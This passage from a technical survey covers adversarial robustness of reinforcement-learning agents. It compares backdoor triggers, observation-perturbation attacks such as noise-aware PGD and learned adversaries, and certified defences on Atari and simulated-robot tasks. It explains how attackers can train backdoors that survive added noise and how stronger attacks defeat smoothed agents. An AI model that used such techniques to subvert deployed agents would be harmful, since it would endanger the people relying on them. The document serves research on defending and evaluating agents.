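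An attacker with a budget for the whole episode can spend it all on a patch shown in a single frame. If the patch has length 6, certifying a success rate of one half from 10,000 perfect episodes requires a σ of about 1.75. If the patch appears in four frames, the required σ rises to about 3.5. In Freeway, three of the policies that Wu and colleagues tested kept their clean scores even at σ = 4, but those policies averaged over 10,000 noisy copies of each observation, whereas policy smoothing gives the agent only one. In Pong, Wu and colleagues recommend a σ of only 0.01 to 0.03 for almost all the policies they tested. At 0.03, the largest total budget with a certified success rate of one half is about 0.1, roughly a sixtieth of what the attacker needs to show the patch in one frame.

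Some triggers are much smaller. In Boxing, Bharti and colleagues' attacker raises one unused byte from 0 to 255. If the user divides every byte by 255, this trigger has length 1 in a single frame. A σ of 0.3 could then be enough to certify one appearance, if the agent can still play with that much noise in the other bytes.

The formula may also be less pessimistic for a backdoor policy than for an ordinary one. In the worst-case game from the tightness proof, the policy checks whether its observation has moved in one particular direction, and a well-made backdoor does much the same. With σ = 1, the noise would hide the 6 by 6 patch from a human viewer, but the patch raises the sum of its 36 pixels by 36, while the noise in that sum has a standard deviation of only 6. A policy that acts on this sum, with a cut-off halfway between the averages with and without the patch, would miss the trigger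 about once in 740 frames. A backdoor trained on clean images might fail under such noise, but an attacker who expects the user to add noise can train the backdoor on noisy images.

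## Which optimum the policy is compared with

"Near-optimal under attack" means little until one says which optimum. There are three values to compare a policy with:

- The clean optimum is the highest value that any policy can reach without an attacker.
- The robust optimum is the highest value that any policy can guarantee against the worst attacker.
- The policy's own clean value is what this particular policy earns without an attacker.

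Suppose these three values are 100, 60 and 55, and the policy earns 50 under the worst attack. Its loss is then 50, 10 or 5, depending on which value it is compared with. Bharti and colleagues' sanitization theorem uses the clean optimum. Zhang and colleagues' total variation bound uses the policy's own clean value, so the bound can be small even for a policy that performs poorly without an attack.

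### When the clean optimum is within reach

Bharti and colleagues can use the most demanding comparison because the triggers they consider leave the agent almost all the information it needs. Suppose clean states don't vary along the directions that projection drops. To make two clean states s and s′ look alike, the attacker needs triggers f and f′ such that s + f = s′ + f′. Projecting both sides removes the triggers and leaves s = s′. Every observation therefore still identifies the true state, so a policy can in principle do as well as it would without an attacker.

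If clean states vary a little along those directions, the attacker can hide that variation by showing the same observation for two states that differ only along them. The theorem's approximation error bounds the resulting loss, so the robust optimum lies within that error of the clean optimum.

An attacker who can move the observation a distance r in any direction can make two states up to 2r apart both appear as the point halfway between them. Suppose the environment puts the agent in one of two such states at random at every step, and each state gives a reward of 1 for a different action. If the attacker always shows the halfway point, no policy can expect more than half the rewards. At γ = 0.99, the clean optimum is 100 and the robust optimum is 50, so no defence could guarantee a loss of at most 10 from the clean optimum.

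### Three states where the clean-optimal policy earns nothing

Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions. "Stay" leaves the agent where it is, and "move" takes it from S1 to S2, S2 to S3, or S3 to S1. The agent earns 1 for moving in S1 or staying in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. The attacker may show any state as any other.

Without an attacker, the best policy moves in S1 and stays in the other two states. It earns 1 at every step, for a value of 100 at γ = 0.99. The attacker can reduce this value to zero by showing S2 when the agent is in S1, and S1 when it is in S2 or S3, so that the agent always takes the wrong action.

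A policy that ignores its observations and tosses a coin is right half the time, whatever the attacker does. The table gives the value of several policies under the worst attack. Zhang and colleagues calculated all the rows except the last.

| Policy | Start in S1 | Start in S2 | Start in S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
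| Move with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move with probability 0.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

Of the eight deterministic memoryless policies, six react differently to different observations, so the attacker can always trigger the wrong action and the agent earns nothing. The other two are "always stay" and "always move", and each earns less than the coin toss from at least one starting state. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one, but Zhang and colleagues' example shows that this fails under attack.

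Moving only 10 per cent of the time is better than the coin toss from every starting state, because the agent still leaves S1 fairly soon and then spends longer collecting rewards in S2 and S3.

No memoryless policy is best from every starting state. Only "always stay" earns 100 from S2 and S3, because the attacker can show any other policy an observation in S2 or S3 that might make it move. But "always stay" earns nothing from S1, where the coin toss earns 50. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the usual definition of an optimal policy probably does not suit this problem, and suggest looking at policies with memory.

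### What memory can and cannot restore

Memory helps because each observation gives the agent information about the true state. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) explains that once the attacker's strategy is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary partially observable MDP. The best policy can then depend on the agent's belief, the probability it assigns to each possible true state.

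In the three-state example, an agent that knows it starts in S1 can ignore its observations. It can move once and then stay forever, which earns the full 100 under any attack. But from S3, the same policy moves to S1 and stays there, earning nothing. So for each starting state there is a policy that earns 100, but the agent has to know which one to use.

Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that no single policy with memory is best from every start in this example. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from S2 and S3, and more than nothing from S1. If the agent starts in S1 and the attacker reports the truth, the agent must at some point have a chance of moving, say after seeing S1 five times. If the agent instead starts in S3, an attacker can report S1 five times. The agent then sees the same observations, so it has the same chance of moving and losing a reward, which puts the policy's value from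 S3 below 100.

The proof assumes that the agent remembers its observations and actions, and it works only if the agent does not see its rewards. An agent that saw its rewards could stay once and learn from a reward of 0 that it was in S1. It could then move to S2 and stay there, earning at least 99 from every start. Assuming that rewards are hidden is reasonable because many deployed agents receive no reward signal.

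If the probability of each starting state is known, a best policy exists. Suppose the three states are equally likely. The attacker can show S1 at every step, so the agent learns nothing from its observations. Whatever the agent has done so far, it is still equally likely to be in each state. Staying earns a reward in two of the three states, and moving does so in only one, so the best policy always stays. The robust optimum is 66.7, compared with a clean optimum of 100.

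### Computing an approximate equilibrium

For a known starting distribution, Kaplowitz and colleagues treat the task as a game in which the attacker gains whatever the agent loses. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. In an ε-equilibrium, neither side can gain more than ε by doing so. They prove that a Nash equilibrium always exists, and that the agent's Nash equilibrium strategies are exactly the policies that reach the robust optimum.

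An optimum can be computed by converting the task into a one-sided partially observable game, in which only one player sees the true state. An existing solver for such games requires both players to move at the same time, but here the attacker chooses an observation before the agent acts, so each step is split in two.

1. In state s, the attacker chooses an observation from B(s). The agent has only a dummy move, and the game passes to a copy of s.
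2. In the copy, the agent chooses an action and the attacker has only a dummy move. The reward and the next state follow from the true s.

Each half-step has a discount factor of √γ, so a whole step still discounts by γ. The reward arrives half a step late, so it is divided by √γ to keep the total value the same.

The solver maintains a lower and an upper bound on the value of the game for each belief. It explores the histories where the gap between the bounds is too large, and stops when the gap at the start of the game is at most ε. The largest random game it solved lasted 10 steps, with four actions and 3.1 million states. Solving it took 2,200 seconds on one laptop core and used 8.6 gigabytes of memory. The reported solving time grows by a factor of 20 to 30 with every two extra steps. At that rate, a game of 20 steps would take about 220 to 1,700 years.

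They also solved a short stretch of the Atari game Freeway, with 12 decisions of 30 frames each. At first the agent found a fixed sequence of actions that was optimal without looking at the screen, so they made the start uncertain, with two possible screens similar enough for the attacker to show one as the other. The value was 0.857 without an attacker, 0.817 when both sides had memory and about 0.759 when neither did, so giving both sides memory recovered roughly 60 per cent of the value lost to the attacker.

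In a smaller example, the value fell from 0.25 when neither side had memory to 0 when both did. Kaplowitz and colleagues conclude that memory can work against the agent. That conclusion needs qualifying, because an agent can always ignore its memory, and an attacker gains nothing from memory against a fixed memoryless policy. If a memoryless policy guaranteed 0.25, the value with memory could not be 0. The agent therefore gets 0.25 only if the rules also forbid the attacker from using memory.

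This ε is measured against a different optimum from the one in the sanitization theorem, and it arises differently. An ε-equilibrium puts the policy's worst-case value within 2ε of the robust optimum, however far that optimum is below the clean one. In the three-state example with equally likely starts, a policy could satisfy this with ε = 0.01 while earning 33 less than the clean optimum. The ε sets when a calculation on a known model stops, and is not an error from limited samples. More computing time reduces it, and the guarantee has no δ or fixed approximation error.

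### If the best action never changes

Other researchers argue instead that the clean and robust optima usually coincide. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, assume that the best action is the same for every observation in the perturbation set. Under this assumption, a policy that always takes the best action for what it observes earns the clean optimum from every starting state, even under attack, so it is optimal both with and without an attacker.

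In a continuous state space, the assumption is so strong that it can make one action best everywhere. Suppose a car's position can be anything from 0 to 1 and the best action never changes within 0.01 of any position. The best action at 0 is then also the best at 0.01, at 0.02, and so on up to 1, so the car doesn't need its sensors to choose an action. Under this assumption, the best action can vary only if the state space has gaps too wide for the attacker to cross.

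Atari screens may have such gaps. An attacker who can change each pixel by one shade of grey can make two screens look alike only if no pixel differs by more than two shades. When an object moves, some pixels usually change by much more than that.

Li and colleagues argue that exceptions are rare in general. They prove that, if action values vary continuously with the state, a perturbation of size ε can change the best action only within ε of a state where two actions tie for best. They put the volume of these exceptional states at around εᵈ, where d is the dimension of the state space. With ε = 0.05 and d = 10, that is about one part in ten trillion.

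But their proof of this rate requires finitely many tied states. Ties between two actions normally form a surface, which contains infinitely many states. If the best action changes halfway across a cube with sides of length 1, the exceptional states fill a slab of thickness 2ε, which is 10 per cent of the cube at ε = 0.05 in any dimension. Even a thin slab can matter if the agent keeps returning to it, as an agent balancing a pole does each time the pole swings past upright.

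The clean optimum is nearly achievable whenever the optimal action values change slowly, even if the best action sometimes changes. Near a tie, the two actions are almost equally good, so confusing them loses little. If each action's optimal value changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance, a wrong choice caused by a perturbation of size ε loses at most 2ℓε. By the performance difference lemma, the total loss is then at most 2ℓε/(1−γ), which is about 3.9 out of 100 for ℓ = 5, ε = 1/255 and γ = 0.99. The argument fails where the values change abruptly, such as at the edge of a cliff or in the three-state example.

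*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, places the assumption on the attacker instead of the task. The attacker may show only observations that have the same best action as the true state. The paper calls the difference from the original model negligible in complex environments, for the same reason as before. But a real attacker would look for the observations that this definition excludes.

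### Why ordinary training still fails

The 2024 paper explains why ordinary training often doesn't produce robust policies, even if the clean-optimal policy it is meant to find is robust. Deep Q-learning reduces the average error in the network's value estimates. A network with a tiny average error can still have large errors in many narrow regions of the state space. If these regions are less than ε apart, every state has one within the attacker's reach. The paper constructs a task where this happens and shows that a small maximum error in that task would leave only a narrow strip of vulnerable states.

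The resulting method, CAR-DQN, is designed to reduce the largest Bellman error, which is the difference between a value estimate and the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The exact maximum is impractical to compute, so the method searches for the worst error around each recorded state and weights the largest errors most heavily.

In the game RoadRunner, an ordinary network scored 41,492 without an attack and 0 when either of two standard attacks shifted pixels by up to one shade. One version of CAR-DQN scored 49,500 without an attack and at least 48,050 under either. Its score also barely dropped in Pong, Freeway and BankHeist. Its higher clean score in RoadRunner may come from extra training rather than robustness, because it started from the ordinary network and trained for another 4.5 million steps. The results suggest that the clean and robust optima are close in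 these games at this size of perturbation.

### The price in clean return

Results were different on robot tasks. In *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary policy-gradient training, which adjusts the policy in small steps that increase its return, with training against the strongest attacker they could find. They tested the policies on four simulated robots with six attacks. They propose bilevel training as a remedy.

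| Task | Clean return: ordinary | Clean: strongest attacker | Clean: bilevel | Worst attacked return: ordinary | Attacked: strongest attacker | Attacked: bilevel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 3,684 | 79 | 1,001 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 4,732 | 336 | 1,270 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | 4,837 | −213 | 1,079 | 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | 5,024 | −3,107 | 1,648 | 2,825 |

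Training against the strongest attacker greatly improved the worst return under attack but reduced the clean return by 32 to 72 per cent. On Ant, the size of the loss depended heavily on the reference point. The robustly trained policy's return under attack was less than 4 per cent below its own clean return but 69 per cent below the return that ordinary training achieved without an attacker.

Li and colleagues still hold that one policy is optimal in both settings, and attribute the failure to find it to the training. Policy-gradient training can stop at a local optimum, a policy that small changes do not improve. The strongest attacker reduces the return of fragile policies most, so robust policies become separated by policies with very low returns, and training gets stuck at a poor local optimum. In a toy task with two states and two actions, training from about a third of the starting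 policies ended at such a point.

Bilevel training uses a weaker attacker, which looks for the observation that changes the action probabilities the most rather than the one that reduces reward the most. It also mixes in some ordinary training. Clean return was higher than with ordinary training on two robots and 4 to 7 per cent lower on the others, so robustness did not require most of the drop in clean return.

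In the same comparison, the penalty on changing action probabilities that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020 reduced the clean return by at most about 5 per cent on any of the four robots. Its worst return under attack was lower than bilevel training's on all four, though only slightly on Hopper. The large trade-off therefore comes from training against the strongest attacker, not from robust training in general.

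Even with bilevel training, the worst attack reduced the return by 34 to 64 per cent. In theory, better training might close this gap, but the theory covers only attacks that never change the best action. Nobody knows the best action in every state of these tasks, so we can't tell whether the tested attacks met this condition. The perturbations, from 0.05 to 0.15 in each coordinate, may also be large enough to hide information that the robot needs. If so, the robust optimum is lower than the clean one, and no training method could close the whole gap.

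## How certified performance compares with performance under attack

A policy's worst-case reward lies between its certified reward and the reward it keeps under the strongest attack tried. A wide gap can come from a loose proof, a weak attack or both. If there is no gap, the certificate is exact and the attack, however simple, is the strongest possible.

This reasoning works only if both numbers are for the same policy, permitted attacks and quantity. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and an agent wins 60 per cent of its games under the worst attack. Its median reward is then 1 and its average is 0.6, so a certificate for the median could exceed the tested average without either being wrong. Many published comparisons fail at least one of these conditions.

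### Policy smoothing on four tasks

Kumar and colleagues certified and attacked agents on four tasks with undiscounted rewards. In Cartpole, the agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright, up to 200. In one-goal Pong, it earns 1 for winning the point. In Freeway, the agent earns a score over 250 steps, and in Mountain Car it earns 1 if the car reaches its destination within 999 steps.

Kumar and colleagues' attacker has one budget for the whole episode. In the three tasks with a fixed list of actions, it considers only actions to which the agent's network assigns values well below that of the best action. If its remaining budget is enough to cause any of these, it causes the most harmful one it can. Otherwise it saves its budget. They tried several thresholds for "well below" and reported the lowest average reward.

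In Cartpole and Pong, the smoothed agent's certified reward was higher than an undefended agent's reward under this attack. A better attack could only strengthen this result, because it would lower the undefended agent's reward and leave the certificate unchanged. The paper does not claim the same for Freeway or Mountain Car. The result also depends on the choice of undefended agent. In Cartpole, an agent that saw the last five frames was much more vulnerable than one that saw only one, probably because the attacker could alter 20 inputs instead of four.

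This comparison involves two different policies, so it doesn't show how tight the certificate is. To measure that, Kumar and colleagues also attacked the smoothed agents, choosing each perturbation by its average effect over 128 noisy copies of the observation. The agents earned far more than their certified reward, but the attack may have been weak, because a smoothed agent acts on only one noisy copy, and a perturbation that works on average can fail on that copy.

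As the budget grows, the certificate becomes trivial for any agent. Suppose scores cannot be negative and all 10,000 recorded episodes reach the maximum. Once sampling error is accounted for at every threshold, the certified average is at most 89 per cent of the maximum for a budget of σ, 58 per cent for 2σ, 21 per cent for 3σ and 4 per cent for 4σ.

Mu and colleagues obtained higher certificates with ReCePS. If these are valid, at least part of the gap in Cartpole and Freeway came from how policy smoothing calculates its certificate. ReCePS's advantage shrank as the noise increased.

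### Nine training methods on Atari games

Wu and colleagues used CROP to certify agents from nine training methods, then attacked them with projected gradient descent (PGD) within the same per-step budget. PGD repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that most favours a wrong action. For the more robust agents, the reward certified by tree search equalled the reward earned under attack over a wide range of budgets.

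When certified performance equals performance under attack, both equal the policy's true worst-case performance, provided that the certificate is valid. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, question whether CROP's certificates are valid, because the certified radius depends on the measured range of the network's value estimates. In their example, the two best actions have average values of 3 and −3. The certified radius is 0.007 if the range is −10 to 10 and 0.086 if it is −3.5 to 3.5, so measuring too narrow a range could inflate the radius twelvefold. But Wu and colleagues, who developed CROP, clip every estimate to the measured range, so the objection applies only to an agent that acts on unclipped estimates.

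The results depended heavily on the game. In Freeway, RadialRL, which trains an agent on bounds for its worst-case loss under small perturbations, had the best certificates. Adding more noise raised the certificates of robustly trained agents but barely raised those of ordinary agents. In Pong, the 2020 penalty on changes in the agent's actions worked best. The tree search gave non-zero certificates there only for small budgets and little noise.

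Some agents kept the same reward under attack but had very different certificates. The attack may have missed a weakness in the agent with the lower certificate, or the proof may have been looser for that agent.

### Simulated robots

In *Policy Optimization with Robustness Certificates*, an earlier version of their CAROL paper, Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri tested CAROL on four simulated robots. The table compares CAROL with the ordinary training method they built it on. The limit is the largest change the attacker can make to any coordinate of the observation.

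| Task | Limit | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | CAROL, clean | CAROL, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,246 | 2,874 | 3,290 | 3,201 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 3,816 | 3,617 | 3,784 | 3,774 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.075 | 7,706 | 2,315 | 5,822 | 3,962 |
| Ant | 0.05 | 4,052 | 406 | 5,697 | 5,362 |

These rewards cannot be compared directly with CAROL's certificates, which cover observation changes of only 1/255 over short runs. The attacks allowed changes 13 to 19 times larger, and the rewards are for whole episodes.

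The attack in the table was also fairly weak because, at each step, it searched for the observation that changed the action most, whether or not that change did much harm later.

### When attacks improve

A learned adversary is a much more demanding test. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) train a second neural network to choose the false observations. Its reward is the negative of the agent's, so it learns to lower the agent's total reward over the whole episode. Attacking a fixed policy is an ordinary MDP, so a perfectly trained adversary would find the exact worst case. In practice, training finds only a strong attack, so the agent's measured reward is still an upper bound on its worst-case reward. Training the adversary requires many episodes against the agent, but not access to the agent's weights.

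They used it on policies that were trained with the penalty from their 2020 paper and had done well against the attacks in that paper. The table includes two of those attacks. One causes the largest change in action, and the other, Robust Sarsa, uses a separately trained estimate of how good each action is.

| Task | Limit | Clean | Largest change of action | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
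| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 |

On Ant, the policy earned more under the weakest of these attacks than with no attack, but lost about 40 per cent of its reward under the learned adversary. On Hopper, the learned adversary was not clearly stronger than Robust Sarsa, because the difference between the two attacks is only 54, while the learned adversary's average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 110. The Hopper results also show that CAROL's 3,201 establishes little, because at the same limit the penalty-trained policy earned 2,652 under the kind of attack used on CAROL and less than half of that under the other two.

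Ordinary policies did far worse. Against the learned adversary, their average rewards were −872 on Ant and −660 on HalfCheetah, because the robots moved away from their goal. Earlier attacks had mostly made the robots stop.

Zhang and colleagues then trained agents and adversaries in alternation. The best version also gave the agent memory and used the penalty. Under the strongest of hundreds of adversaries, it earned rewards from 1,772 on Hopper to 4,806 on HalfCheetah. They trained 21 agents for each setting and reported the one with median robustness, so the figures do not depend on one unusually good run.

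A learned adversary is less effective on images because it has to choose a value for every pixel. PA-AD, a later attack from 2022, solves this by learning only which way to push the agent's action, then using gradients to calculate the pixel changes. Sun and colleagues used it on Walker2d and Hopper against an agent trained by the alternating method. The agent's normalised reward fell from 0.83 to 0.175. An ordinary agent's fell from 0.87 to 0.13, so the alternating training helped very little on this test.

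*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) also reports that earlier robust methods were not robust enough against stronger attacks. Its method replaces the alternating training with a virtual version, so the agent can learn from stored experience.

In their paper on the tension between optimality and robustness, Li and colleagues list newer attacks that harm even robustly trained agents. One perturbs images in directions that many policies are sensitive to, so the attacker need not tailor it to a particular policy. Another coordinates its changes over time. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for testing agents under attack, notes that coordinated changes can also be harder to detect.

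### Smoothed agents under a better attack

Sun and colleagues found that earlier smoothed agents had lost most of their clean reward to noise and were less robust than they had appeared under the usual attacks.

The usual PGD attack calculates its perturbation on an image without noise, but a smoothed agent acts only on noisy images. Sun and colleagues therefore add noise as strong as the agent's while searching for the perturbation. The table shows the effect on one of their own smoothed agents when the attack can change each pixel by up to 0.05, or about 13 shades of grey.

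| Game | No attack | Usual PGD | PGD with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

In Freeway, the agent seemed to lose only 6 per cent of its score when tested with the usual attack, but the true loss was at least 81 per cent. This casts doubt on tests of other smoothed agents that used only that attack. It does not affect the CROP results where the reward under attack equalled a valid certified lower bound, since no attack can push the reward below such a bound.

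To recover the clean reward, Sun and colleagues trained a second network to remove the noise before the agent acts. The smoothed agent, S-DQN, makes many noisy copies of the image, denoises each one, and counts the action selected for each copy as a vote. Vote shares lie between 0 and 1, so the certificate does not need the range of the value estimates. The next table gives normalised rewards averaged over the same three games. For smoothed agents, the attack is the version with noise.

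| Agent | Clean | Attack, 0.01 | Attack, 0.03 | Attack, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RadialRL | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| RadialRL, noise added afterwards | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| S-DQN built on ordinary agent | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| S-DQN built on RadialRL | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

Adding noise to a finished RadialRL agent removed two thirds of its clean reward. The strongest attack shown then reduced its reward by only another 0.07, but largely because so little remained. Kumar and colleagues also trained their agents with noise, although Sun and colleagues describe earlier smoothing as applied only at test time. The 0.31 therefore shows the effect of adding noise to an agent that never trained with it, and policy smoothing as originally proposed may reduce reward less.

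S-DQN also had higher certified rewards than the earlier smoothed agents, but its certificates and test results cover very different attacks. Changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 screen by 0.05 gives an L2 distance of 4.2, but in Sun and colleagues' example with σ = 0.1 and 100 noisy copies, even a unanimous vote would certify a radius of only about 0.12. At the attack limits where S-DQN's advantage is largest, almost all the evidence for it comes from tests.

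### A loose proof, no proof and the wrong attacker

A valid bound can fall far below what an agent achieves. In the full game of Pong, played to 21 goals, Kumar and colleagues' certificate for the smoothed agent was lower than the reward an undefended agent kept under attack, because the proof must cover the case where one perturbation ruins every later point. Protecting 25 times as many points against the same attack on each takes about five times the noise, but a longer game does not increase the noise the agent can tolerate. The sample requirement for sanitization is similarly loose.

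A high test score without a certificate can drop sharply when someone finds a better attack. S-DQN's score of 32 points in Freeway was uncertified because its certificate did not extend to pixel changes of 0.05. The new attack exposed a weakness that the policy already had.

A certificate can also be valid and tight for an attacker that differs from the real one. Kumar and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter each frame only once, which fits someone tampering with a camera. Their certificate does not cover malware on a robot's computer, which could alter a stored frame differently at each step that the agent keeps it in memory. Tests that also allowed only one change per frame would not reveal this gap. The missing-brick trigger in Breakout exposed a similar mismatch for projection, because the trigger lay partly inside the safe subspace.

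### What to look for in a reported certificate

Six items determine what a certified number is worth to a user. The table applies them to four of the methods.

| Item | Projection | Policy smoothing | CROP tree search | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack class and budget | Triggers perpendicular to the safe subspace, with a limit on average observation length | Total L2 budget for the episode | L2 budget per step | Limit per coordinate at each step, 1/255 in the experiments |
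| Quantity bounded | Expected discounted reward | Expected total reward | Lowest total reward from one start, in a deterministic game | Expected reward over a short run |
| Reference value | Clean optimum | None | None | None |
| Confidence | 1−δ | 95 per cent | Falls with each vulnerable state searched | No allowance for sampling in the published figures |
| Unverified constants | Lipschitz constant, eigengap | None | None, if the agent clips its estimates | Error of the learned model, set to zero |
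| Clean performance given up | None in the original games, about half in a later retest | Depends on the noise | Depends on the noise | About 24 per cent on HalfCheetah, almost none elsewhere |

The budget must be stated with a unit and a duration, because a limit of 0.05 can apply to one pixel, one frame or a whole episode. Some papers fix the reward instead and report the largest budget that still guarantees it. Wang and colleagues define their certified radius this way, so a larger radius is better only if the guaranteed reward is the same.

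Comparisons between methods also depend on which quantity each certificate bounds. Li and colleagues' risk-sensitive certificate (2026) bounds a measure that, for small β, is roughly the average reward plus β/2 times the variance. Suppose β = −0.05 and two agents have normally distributed rewards averaging 90 when not under attack. The measure is 87.5 for the first agent, whose standard deviation is 10, and 67.5 for the second, whose standard deviation is 30. A certificate of 65 would be 22.5 below the unattacked value for the first agent but only 2.5 below it for the second, although their average rewards are equal.

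If the table gives no reference value, the user has to supply one, ideally the clean reward of the best available undefended policy. Comparing the smoothed agent with its own clean reward would hide any reward already lost to the noise.

The stated confidence can also be too high if someone computes several certificates and reports only the best one. If certificates are computed at four noise levels, each with a 5 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 20 per cent. A user can avoid this by choosing the noise level on one set of episodes and certifying on another, or by allowing only a 1.25 per cent chance of error for each certificate.
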